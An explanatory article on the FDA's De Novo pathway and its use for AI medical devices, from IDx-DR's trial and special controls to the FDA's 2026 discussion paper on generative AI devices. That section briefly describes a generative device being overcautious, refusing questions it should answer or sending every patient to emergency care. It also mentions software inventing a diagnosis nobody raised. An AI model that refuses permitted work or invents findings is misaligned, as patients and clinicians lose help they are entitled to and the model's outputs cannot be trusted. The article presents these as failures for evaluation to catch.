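# The FDA De Novo pathway as a model for regulating novel AI capabilities

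## How does the FDA's De Novo pathway work, and why was it created?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses De Novo classification to let new kinds of medical devices onto the market if they pose low to moderate risk and resemble nothing already on sale. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, the maker may sell the device, and the agency also writes the rules for later devices of the same kind. Several AI devices have come to market this way, including IDx-DR in 2018, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. General-purpose AI poses a related problem because developers release models with new abilities that existing rules and tests do not cover.

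### The gap in the 1976 law

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the FDA authority over medical devices, which the law divides into three classes. The criteria, as they stand in the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), turn on how much regulation a device needs:

- **Class I:** general controls are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. General controls are basic duties that apply to all devices, such as registration, labeling and reporting of harm.
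- **Class II:** general controls are not enough by themselves, but the FDA has enough information to write special controls that supply the assurance. Special controls are requirements for one type of device, such as particular tests, warnings or training.
- **Class III:** the information supports neither lower class, and the device sustains or supports life, is of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

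Most class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), a full review of the individual product. Makers of lower-class devices usually file a 510(k) notification, seeking to show "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technological characteristics or differences that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Devices on sale before the 1976 law served as the first predicates. *Beyond the 510(k)* (Aboy, Crespo and Stern, 2024) reports that about 99% of the more than 155,000 devices the FDA has cleared or approved since then took the 510(k) route.

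A device with no predicate had no such route. Any device that was not in commercial distribution before May 28, 1976 automatically goes into class III by law, "regardless of the level of risk posed by the new device," according to an FDA order in the Federal Register (2023), and stays there until the agency acts. A low-risk device with no predicate therefore faced the same review as an artificial heart valve.

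This gave manufacturers a reason to play down whatever was new about their devices. Aboy and colleagues write that companies presented even novel products as equivalent to old ones, and were wary of real innovation because a failed comparison meant going through premarket approval (PMA). They mention a modern digital cough detector that the FDA cleared with a medical magnetic tape recorder as its predicate.

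Congress first addressed the problem in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 (FDAMA). Section 207 let a maker ask the FDA to classify a new device afresh (hence "De Novo"), based on its actual risk. But the maker first had to file a 510(k) and fail it, and then had 30 days to submit the request, according to the FDA's *Device Classification Under Section 513(f)(2)(De Novo)*. Few makers used the procedure. *Left to Their Own Devices*, a 2010 critique of device review, counted 52 devices since 1997 and called the procedure "relatively obscure." One of its cases was a magnetic brain stimulator from Neuronetics. The randomized trial was negative, but the company won clearance for a modified use that it had found by reanalyzing the same trial, an analysis the critique considered questionable.

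Section 607 of the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 (FDASIA) lets a maker that finds no predicate file a De Novo request directly, without first submitting a 510(k). Aboy and colleagues counted no more than 10 De Novo cases in any year before the change and more than 20 in every year from 2013 to 2022. From 2017 to August 2023, 97% of cases were direct requests. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed the 30-day limit for makers who file a De Novo request after a failed 510(k).

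The De Novo pathway had no regulation of its own until October 2021, although the FDA had issued one for 510(k) reviews within a year of the 1976 act (FDA Law Blog, *FDA Publishes De Novo Classification Final Rule with Few Changes*, 2021). The new rule, in force since January 2022, set out what a request must contain, how the FDA reviews it and on what grounds the agency can refuse it. In its economic analysis of the rule, the FDA explained that it needed a regulation, rather than guidance alone, to turn away deficient requests and to assure makers that it would keep their data confidential before a grant.

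### One request, step by step

The maker first shows that the device is new. The FDA's guidance to applicants, *De Novo Classification Process* (2021), suggests searching the agency's public databases and explaining why each near match does not fit. It also strongly recommends a "Pre-Submission," an early consultation about eligibility, likely controls and the evidence to collect. Instead of relying on a search, a maker can rely on a failed 510(k) if it failed because the device had no predicate, had a new intended use, or used technology that raised different questions of safety and effectiveness. A device that failed only because its performance data were too weak generally does not qualify. Nor does a device whose type already has an approved PMA, for which the law provides a separate reclassification procedure.

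Next, the maker lists every probable risk to health that it knows of or reasonably should know of, and matches each one to a control. The InSpace spacer, for example, is a balloon-like implant that sits temporarily between shoulder tissues in patients with massive, irreparable rotator cuff tears. In its Federal Register order, the FDA required sterilization validation, tests for fever-causing contamination, shelf-life testing and labeling to address the risk of infection. It required biocompatibility evaluation, animal and other non-clinical testing, and labeling to address adverse tissue reactions. It also required clinical testing to address the risk that the spacer would slip or collapse and bring no relief.

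These entries became the special controls for all "resorbable shoulder spacers." They are fairly general. For example, clinical testing must evaluate whether the device improves shoulder function and reduces symptoms, but the regulation sets no minimum improvement. A later manufacturer knows what evidence to submit but has to work out with the FDA how good the results must be.

The request must also include full reports of laboratory and animal studies, software testing and clinical results, where applicable. The amount of evidence the FDA requires depends on the device and its use. Earlier research cited by Aboy and colleagues found that about 20% of De Novo devices reached the market without a pivotal study, the main clinical trial that normally supports an authorization.

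The most disputed provision of the 2021 rule lets the FDA inspect facilities before it decides on a De Novo request. Several commenters, including the device industry's trade association AdvaMed, argued that the agency lacked the authority. As FDA Law Blog laid out the argument, the statute expressly allows the FDA to withhold approval of a PMA if a factory falls short of quality rules. For 510(k)s, it bars such inspections unless a violation would probably create a serious risk to health. The statute has neither provision for De Novo requests.

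The FDA replied that section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already empowers it to enter any factory where a company makes devices. It promised to inspect only when it doubts the integrity of the study data or when a critical or novel manufacturing process bears on safety. Its examples include a whistleblower's complaint about a trial site and a new sterilization method with little published history. In the second kind of case, inspectors would check whether the proposed special controls are adequate, rather than audit compliance. The agency expected to inspect for a small percentage of requests, and said it was already doing so before the rule. Section 704 is a good answer on the power to enter, but a weaker one to the critics' narrower point that Congress tied factory inspections to the approval decision for PMAs and did not do so for De Novo requests.

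Once a De Novo request arrives, the FDA has 15 days to check that it is complete enough to review. It then searches for a predicate itself and examines the evidence. If something is missing, the agency can put the review on hold and ask for it, and the maker has 180 days to answer before the De Novo request lapses.

### The decision and its effects

A device passes the legal test if general controls, or general and special controls together, provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective for its intended use. Under those controls, the probable benefit to health must outweigh any probable injury or illness. "Low to moderate risk" is shorthand for devices that pass. One commenter on the 2021 rule objected that some implants in class II were potentially life-saving or life-threatening and belonged in class III. The FDA answered that the law requires it to choose class II if controls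 are sufficient for a potentially life-supporting device. A device that could fail dangerously can therefore still belong in class II if its makers know how to test for and prevent the failure.

A grant takes effect on the date of the FDA's letter, and the maker can start selling the device immediately. The grant also creates a device type, with a definition and, in class II, a set of special controls that the agency adds to the Code of Federal Regulations. The shoulder spacer's entry appeared in January 2023, 18 months after the grant. The device also becomes a predicate, so makers of similar devices can file a 510(k) instead of a De Novo request, but they must show substantial equivalence and meet the special controls.

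The second effect is immediate. One commenter asked for a "safe harbor" of several years before competitors could rely on a new device, to protect patients and reward innovation. The FDA refused because the statute makes the device a predicate without any waiting period. If two makers have De Novo requests pending for the same type of device and the FDA grants one, it will decline the other, according to its guidance. The declined applicant can reuse its file in a 510(k), but must satisfy controls based on a competitor's product.

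If the evidence does not show that any set of controls would be adequate, the FDA declines the request and gives its reasons in writing. The device remains in class III, and the maker cannot legally sell it. The maker can collect more data and file a new De Novo request, or apply for a PMA. PMA approval covers only the individual device, and later devices cannot use it as a predicate for a 510(k). The FDA can therefore decline to write rules for a whole type of device and still judge a single device on more evidence, without having to choose between weak rules and an outright ban.

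### Numbers, times and fees

The FDA grants fewer than half of De Novo requests. In August 2026, it reported that its device center had accepted 155 requests for review from fiscal years 2023 and 2024. The center granted 66 and declined 36, and the other 53 were withdrawn or deleted. Of the requests from fiscal 2025, it had granted 28 and declined 7 by the end of June 2026, with 12 still pending. In the FDA's radiology office, 411 of the 455 510(k) notifications accepted from fiscal 2024 (90%) ended in clearance, while the FDA granted 40% of that year's De Novo requests.

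The statute gives the FDA 120 days to decide a De Novo request. The agency's user-fee agreement with industry set a looser target of deciding 70% of requests within 150 days in fiscal 2023 to 2025, rising to 80% for 2026 and 90% for 2027. The FDA met the 150-day goal for 94% of requests from fiscal 2023 and 99% from fiscal 2024. These are "FDA days," which exclude the time a maker spends answering questions. Total time averaged 270 days for requests from fiscal 2023 and 248 days for those from fiscal 2024, down from 651 days for those from fiscal 2009. The FDA's own share averaged 131 days for 2023 and 121 days for 2024, slightly over the statutory limit.

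The table compares the three routes. The fees are for fiscal 2027 and come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. The 2025 totals come from Emergo by UL's *US FDA issues 2025 annual report medical device regulatory activities*. The review times are long-run averages from Aboy and colleagues.

| Route | What the maker must show | Standard fee | Authorized in 2025 | Average review |
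|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | $28,653 | 3,238 | 150 days |
| De Novo | That controls give reasonable assurance for a new type | $191,020 | 27 | 338 days |
| PMA | Safety and effectiveness of the individual device | $636,732 | 41 | 399 days |

Small businesses pay $47,755 for a De Novo request, a quarter of the standard fee. In fiscal 2025, 81% of those who submitted requests qualified as small businesses, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. The same document describes proposed changes for the next fee agreement, including a walkthrough meeting in the first 30 days, more time for makers to fix deficiencies, and a new "not grantable" decision. The current fee law expires on September 30, 2027.

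### The costs and benefits of going first

The first maker of a new type of device pays nearly seven times the 510(k) fee, waits longer and produces the evidence for the whole category. Aboy and colleagues compare later makers to generic drug makers, except that the first device maker, unlike the maker of a new drug, gets no period of market exclusivity for its clinical data. They suggest this could discourage De Novo requests, especially for software, which competitors can develop quickly and cheaply.

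The first maker also has an advantage because it can influence the special controls. Apple tested its electrocardiogram (ECG) app for the Apple Watch on 602 people at five sites. The study compared the app's detection of an irregular heart rhythm with cardiologists' readings of a standard ECG. The special controls that followed require clinical performance testing of every later app of the type, so competitors still had to run a clinical study, although they did not need to submit a De Novo request. Of the five follow-on clearances that Aboy and colleagues list, three went to Apple, one to Samsung and one to Fitbit.

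Patents can raise the barrier further. If the controls depend on a patented feature, a follower may be admitting infringement by claiming equivalence, but may fail the equivalence test if it denies using the feature. In machine learning, a company with a very large dataset could argue for an accuracy standard that few others can reach. Aboy and colleagues therefore urge the FDA to check that the controls an applicant proposes are necessary for safety and effectiveness. They conclude that the net effect on competition is ambiguous. That seems right on their evidence, because they document review times and the Apple case in detail but do not measure how many companies the cost of going first has deterred or how many followers the controls have shut out.

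## What has the pathway done with AI devices since 2018?

IDx-DR is the best-documented AI device to receive a De Novo grant. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. A staff member in a primary care office photographs both eyes, and within seconds the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease or that the images are too poor to judge. No clinician reads the images. The FDA received the De Novo request on January 12, 2018, and granted it 89 days later, on April 11. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorized in any field of medicine.

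The software has separate detectors, most of them neural networks, for the signs that eye doctors look for, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A second algorithm combines their outputs into one answer.

### The IDx-DR trial

From January to July 2017, the maker, IDx, enrolled 900 adults at 10 primary care sites. All had diabetes, and none had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Afterwards, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the patients' eyes, along with a scan of retinal thickness. Three readers at an independent reading center in Wisconsin graded the pictures without seeing the software's results. IDx paid for the study, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

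In total, 819 people had both a grade and a software result. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It returned a negative result for 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. It flagged every patient with the more advanced grades of retinopathy.

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics in *IDx-DR*, gives performance thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Both results were higher, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true figure could be below 85%. The trial could still succeed because the statistical test used lower figures. Abràmoff and colleagues explain in their methods that the null hypotheses were a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and that IDx had to reject both, with a 2.5% chance of error on each. The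 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, which the designers used to calculate how many patients they needed. The lower confidence bounds were 81.1% and 86.5%, so the trial gave strong evidence that sensitivity was above 75% but did not prove that it was above 85%.

Missing data did not change the outcome. The reading center had no complete grade for 40 people. If all 40 grades had contradicted the software, sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%.

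The result was also well below the 97% that a nearly identical system had scored on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to novice operators, a less selective group of patients and a reference standard that was stricter because the reading center saw more of the retina than the software did. They also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases on the same grading scale.

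The FDA judged that the benefits outweighed the risks partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch a missed case, and because a false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

### What a positive result means

Of the 238 people whom the software flagged, 173 had the disease. This share, 72.7%, is the positive predictive value. It depends on how common the disease is among the people tested:

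PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

About 24% of the people in the trial had more than mild retinopathy, in part because IDx began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar partway through the trial to find enough cases. Among the 500 analyzable participants not recruited this way, 97 (19%) had the disease.

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people and one in ten has the disease. The software finds 87 of the 100 cases, but it also flags 94 of the 900 people without the disease. Of the 181 people it refers, only 87 (about 48%) have the disease, even though the software is as accurate as before. Negative results are more reliable than in the trial, with about 98% correct instead of 95.7%.

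A competitor's trial shows the same effect. According to the clearance documents in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, that device had a sensitivity of 93.0% and a specificity of 91.4%, both higher than IDx-DR's. Its positive predictive value was only 60%, because just 57 of the 462 people analyzed (about 12%) had the disease. A clinic comparing the two products by predictive value alone would pick the less accurate one, so it also needs to know who took part in each trial.

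### The special controls and the risks they address

The grant created a device type called "retinal diagnostic software device," at 21 CFR 886.1100. The FDA identified three risks and matched each to controls:

| Risk | Special controls |
|---|---|
| A false positive leads to unnecessary procedures | Clinical performance testing; software verification, validation and hazard analysis; a protocol for technical changes |
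| A false negative delays examination or treatment | The same controls, plus labeling |
| The operator fails to supply usable images | Training; human factors testing; labeling |

Clinical testing must measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals, under the conditions in which people will use the device. It must also show how much results vary between operators and between cameras. IDx measured this variation by having three operators photograph 24 people ten times each on two cameras. All but one of the 235 usable sets of images gave the same result as the other sets from that person.

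The software documentation must describe the algorithm, the minimum camera specifications, and how component failures and security flaws are managed. Human factors testing must check whether the training works. The label must describe the patients and clinics in the trial and warn that the device screens only for the stated disease and that patients need follow-up care.

As with the shoulder spacer, the regulation sets no minimum result. The 85% and 82.5% figures belonged to IDx's trial alone.

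### From a change protocol to a change plan

AI developers often want to retrain or adjust a model after release, and a change that reduces missed cases may increase false alarms. One of the special controls therefore requires a protocol that describes how large a technical change must be to significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under IDx's protocol, the company had to file a new 510(k) before releasing a change of that size.

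IDx's protocol only identified the changes that needed another review. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review such changes in advance. In the plan, the maker describes specific future changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission.

In February 2023, the FDA granted a De Novo request for software from Caption Health that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. The agency made predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) part of the device type. The Federal Register order, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), lists three risks. Two come from changes to the software: an authorized change could make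 the output inaccurate, or users could misunderstand what had changed. Makers must document the planned changes and the methods for testing them, and assess the risks. The label must include a version history, current performance, and an explanation of how users will learn of updates.

The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for AI devices in August 2025. *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (Laurent, 2026) cites a study of devices authorized between 2023 and 2025 that found few makers had used PCCPs but could not identify why.

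### The devices that followed

Since the IDx-DR grant, the FDA has issued at least seven 510(k) clearances for retinal software, spread over four companies. Eyenuk's EyeArt was the first competitor cleared, in 2020, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. RegDataLab's *PIB — Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device Class II* lists later versions of EyeArt and IDx-DR, as well as AEYE-DS in 2022 and 2024. The newest clearance, for iPredict-DR, came on July 2, 2026. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, it took 220 days, more than twice as long as IDx-DR's De Novo request.

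AEYE Health named IDx-DR as its predicate but still ran its own prospective trial, with 531 people at eight sites, novice operators and an independent reading center. Its test was harder in one respect, because the lower confidence bounds had to exceed 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. They reached 83.3% and 88.2%. On the raw counts, IDx-DR's bounds of 81.1% and 86.5% would have narrowly missed both targets. The standard had risen even though the regulation sets no numerical threshold. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), written largely by the company's staff, has since reported on three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients.

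Not every clearance involved a new trial. Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0 (K223357)* lists a retrospective analysis of earlier clinical data for a 2023 version of EyeArt. But Digital Diagnostics, IDx's successor, ran a new prospective study at eight primary care sites when it paired its software with a cheaper handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that this camera takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a narrower view.

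The other influential grant of 2018 went to Viz.AI Contact, which checks brain scans for signs of a blocked artery and alerts a stroke specialist. Radiology Today reported that the company used a clinical study and real-world evidence to show that specialists could be notified sooner. The grant allowed other triage software for medical images to use the 510(k) route, and companies have since developed such software for uses well beyond stroke. Aidoc's BriefCase, for example, flags scans that may show a blood clot in the lungs.

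Heart software has spread in a similar way. In August 2023, the FDA granted a De Novo request for Viz HCM, which analyzes ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* defines the device type as software that flags any single cardiovascular condition for further testing, but excludes software that detects irregular heart rhythms. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380 — Cardiovascular Machine Learning-Based Notification Software* lists 12 devices under seven product codes, which the FDA uses to label narrower groups of devices. Five of the 12 look for a weak pumping heart, and others look for coronary artery disease, pulmonary hypertension or protein deposits in the heart. One predicts the risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, which is close to the kind of detection the definition excludes.

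The order adding this device type to the Code of Federal Regulations took effect on September 11, 2026, according to *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026). The FDA had originally classified it on August 3, 2023, more than 37 months earlier. Caption Health's order took almost 40 months. Competitors can file during the delay, but until the order appears, anyone who wants to read the controls has to find them in the FDA's grant documents instead of the Code.

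The FDA continues to grant De Novo requests for new types of AI device. In February 2026, it granted one for Delivery Date AI, which predicts a delivery date from pregnancy ultrasound images, according to Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI (DEN250007)*. In the second quarter of 2026, it granted one for neuropacs, which helps distinguish Parkinson's disease from similar disorders on brain scans. The special controls for neuropacs require tests of accuracy and reproducibility against a clinically relevant reference standard, and clinicians may not rely on the software alone, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*.

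De Novo grants are still a small share of AI device authorizations. Laurent tabulated the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices on September 5, 2026, and found 1,614 entries. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 (2.5%) through De Novo and 21 (1.3%) through PMA. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete. The list also counts authorizations, so a product with several versions appears more than once. An earlier study that Laurent cites found 736 distinct devices among 1,016 authorizations.

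### Do later devices get enough scrutiny?

Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that the 510(k) comparison does not work for AI because two neural networks with the same design may behave differently, whereas two physical devices with the same design usually behave alike. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers retrained BERT, an early language model, several times and changed only the random starting values of the final layer, yet accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. A finding that two AI devices have the "same technological characteristics" is therefore weak evidence that the second one works.

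The comparisons also form chains. WRDensity, AI software for assessing breast density that the FDA cleared in 2020, has a chain of predicates that runs back through non-AI products to 1991, where the FDA's records of it end. The problem is older than the current AI boom. *Left to Their Own Devices* traced a 2008 test for the origin of tumors to software for autoimmune disease, and from there to a 1995 screening system for illegal drugs. All three compared a sample with a database. Hardian Health's *Is the US 510(k) process robust enough for AI?* objects that software for finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays shares a product code with software for finding brain aneurysms, simply because both do triage.

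Audits have also found gaps in the evidence for AI devices. Kim cites a 2024 study in which only 3% of AI devices had a disclosed clinical trial. Laurent cites a *JAMA Network Open* study of 903 devices, which found that a substantial share had an explicit statement that no one had done a performance study. Another analysis covered 1,357 devices and found that only three had evidence on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. The 3% figure counts only disclosed trials, so the FDA may have seen others, but undisclosed trials are little help to a hospital choosing a product.

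In the retinal class, the special controls require every maker to submit clinical performance data, so AEYE Health could not rely on IDx-DR's results alone. This means Kim goes too far in describing 510(k) as a route with no testing requirements. Kim acknowledges that at least one class II category has thorough controls relevant to AI, but finds none in the five largest AI categories, which hold nearly half of all AI devices. Kim adds that almost all AI devices are in categories that began with non-AI products. Much of the criticism therefore concerns devices that entered through old categories and never faced controls written for AI. The chain behind WRDensity is one example. This criticism is a reason to update those categories or require De Novo requests more often, not to distrust the De Novo grants themselves.

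The retinal controls, however, do not require a prospective trial, a direct comparison with the predicate, or evidence that patients later got treatment and kept their sight. The controls for other classes require less. Caption Health's, for example, require tests on an independent set of images, with enough cases from important groups of patients, but not a trial in working clinics.

According to *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makers of devices with a general indication usually do not submit performance data for specific clinical tasks. Kim also worries that doctors could come to treat a triage alert as a diagnosis, a use that the FDA never reviewed, though Kim presents this as a possibility rather than a documented practice.

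Later devices could also receive less scrutiny. The FDA (2025) has sought comment on a petition to exempt several kinds of radiology software, including triage software, from 510(k) under certain conditions. The comment period closed on February 27, 2026. Makers of exempt devices would still have to meet the special controls, but the FDA would no longer check their evidence before sale.

### Evidence from use

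AI devices often perform worse outside the setting where developers built them. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 radiology algorithms, 70 of which performed worse on outside data. Performance fell by 5% or less for about half and by more than 20% for a few. These results support the requirement to test retinal software under real conditions of use and suggest that one trial cannot show how a device will perform everywhere.

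Hospital records are an imperfect check on the software's accuracy. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025), a study of BriefCase, used the radiologist's own final report as the reference standard. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026), radiologists could see the software's output while they read every scan. If an alert influences the radiologist's reading, comparing the software with that reading can make the software look more accurate than it is. IDx-DR's trial avoided this problem because the graders never saw the software's output.

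IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is in more than 1,000 clinics, according to its maker. The FDA's *TPLC* record for retinal software shows no recalls and one adverse-event report, from 2025, which involved glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye. IDx-DR's label warns that it does not screen for glaucoma. Having only one report is weak evidence of safety, because the most likely harm is a missed case. That may be discovered only years later, when the patient loses vision and nobody thinks to report the software.

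## What counts as new, and how is the FDA handling generative AI?

Whether a device is legally new depends on its intended use and the safety questions it raises. A device with a far more advanced model than any other on the market is therefore not new if it passes the substantial equivalence test, and it can go through 510(k).

### Similar models, different uses

In September 2026, DeepHealth announced 510(k) clearance for Chest XRay, which it built on a foundation model, a general model that can be adapted to many tasks. The software marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026), including lung nodules and collapsed lungs (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026). Software has long pointed out suspicious areas to radiologists, and the FDA accepted a predicate even though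 the model may be new. Aidoc had already won clearance in December 2024 for a rib fracture triage tool derived from its own foundation model (Innolitics, *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*).

Cognita Chest X-Ray examines the same kind of image but drafts a written report. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that it received the designation in March 2026. This status gives a maker more contact with the FDA during development, but not permission to sell the device. In late November, Harrison.ai announced the same status for its own report-drafting software (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). A draft report can contain a false statement about anything in the image, so comparing report-drafting software with older detection software would leave many risks unexamined.

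A system that questions patients and advises them what to do is even further from any predicate. But conversation alone does not make a device new. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in December 2025. The product uses a large language model (LLM) for the conversation, but it follows a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises.

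That clearance appears to conflict with a statement from the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. In September 2026, a department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled device. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) may explain the discrepancy. Its definition covers only devices in which generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality," and the FDA may regard UpDoc's protocol, not its language model, as the essential part. The department's statement also implies that no generative AI-enabled device had received a De Novo grant by then. According to Innolitics, the two AI devices that received De Novo grants in the second quarter were neuropacs and software for assessing burn wounds.

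### The FDA's position in 2024

The FDA wrote the 2024 document for the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee. Any device with a new intended use needs a De Novo request or a PMA, including one that uses generative AI. The FDA's examples of new uses include diagnosis across broad areas of medicine, and care delivered directly to patients with little or no professional oversight.

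Even a familiar intended use may not be enough for a 510(k). The FDA thought that when a generative device is compared with a non-generative predicate, its technology would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, which would rule out a 510(k) and leave De Novo or PMA. DeepHealth's clearance is compatible with this view, because testers can check marked findings against radiologists' readings as usual, whatever model produced them.

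The intended use can itself be hard to define. In one FDA example, software meant to summarize a patient's visit goes beyond summarizing when it invents a diagnosis that nobody raised. In another, an app reports known interactions between herbs and drugs. The FDA considers such an app low risk and generally leaves it alone, but a generative version might also recommend a different combination as treatment. This is a serious problem for De Novo because the intended use determines which risks the maker lists and which tests it runs.

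The FDA may need details of the architecture, training methods and data of the foundation model a device is built on, but it recognized that device makers could struggle to get them. Under its existing guidance on off-the-shelf software, a maker that gives up control over the software is still responsible for the device. When the committee met, the FDA had never authorized a device whose model continued to learn in use.

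For class II devices, the FDA suggested special controls that would require monitoring after sale, or notification when a device does not perform as intended. Industry and clinicians disagreed about whether this was enough. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the trade association AdvaMed argued the FDA already had the tools it needed, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways.

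### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper sets no policy, is not draft guidance, and leaves open whether existing law permits the approaches it describes.

The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each software function by how independently it acts and by the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing the user toward an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting autonomously.

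In the FDA examples that Innolitics gives, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice about whether to go to the emergency room with chest pain ranks high, even though both only provide information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. Functions for patients may rank higher because patients cannot easily check the output. The FDA would also consider how a conversation might develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions.

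#### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

Before sale, the FDA would evaluate a device in two stages. The first, benchmarking, uses large sets of standard test cases outside the clinic. The FDA's reasoning, which Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes, is that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test a representative sample. The FDA proposes ten benchmark elements in four groups and would choose among them according to the device's intended use and risk:

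| Group | Examples of what testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognition of emergencies, resistance to manipulation, false confidence |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge of guidelines, follow-up questions, dose calculations, clear communication |
| Generalizability | Consistency when a question is reworded; performance across accents and literacy levels |
| Agentic conduct | Detection of tool errors; human approval before irreversible steps |

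A device can fail by being too cautious, such as by sending every patient to the emergency room or refusing questions it should answer. Experts who grade the answers must be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, and the same would apply to an LLM used as a grader. The FDA also warns that public benchmarks can leak into a model's training data, become too easy, or fail to represent real patients.

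The second stage, clinical confirmation, tests how the device performs with real users and in clinical work. A maker could run the device on past patients' data, or in a clinic with the outputs hidden from staff. The maker could also use actors as patients, ask clinicians to judge the device's answers on real cases, or run a prospective study. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device.

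In the IDx-DR trial, each patient either had more than mild retinopathy or did not, so the researchers could count errors. Medical advice often has no single right answer. The FDA therefore suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice," as DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports. An average could hide rare but dangerous mistakes that few clinicians would make, so the comparison would also need a limit on serious errors. The FDA has left open how large these studies should be.

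#### The model behind the device

The FDA would evaluate the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, not the foundation model alone. This follows from device law, since the same model might support both a low-risk reminder tool and a system that adjusts insulin. But the foundation model's developer can change the model without the device maker's agreement. The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls would let device makers detect and respond to such updates, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

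To help with missing information, the FDA suggests voluntary "master files," in which a model developer would give the FDA confidential details such as the origins of the training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to prove their own products safe and effective. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little reason to take part.

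The FDA has no separate framework for agentic systems, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps and may use outside tools. It notes that some may be devices and others may not, and asks whether they need additional evaluation and oversight.

#### Less certainty before sale

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

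Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, strongly favors the trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model in one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before its first sale. Lenz is more skeptical that the FDA would follow through. Earlier guidance on PMA and De Novo decisions allowed some questions to be settled with data collected after sale, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data.

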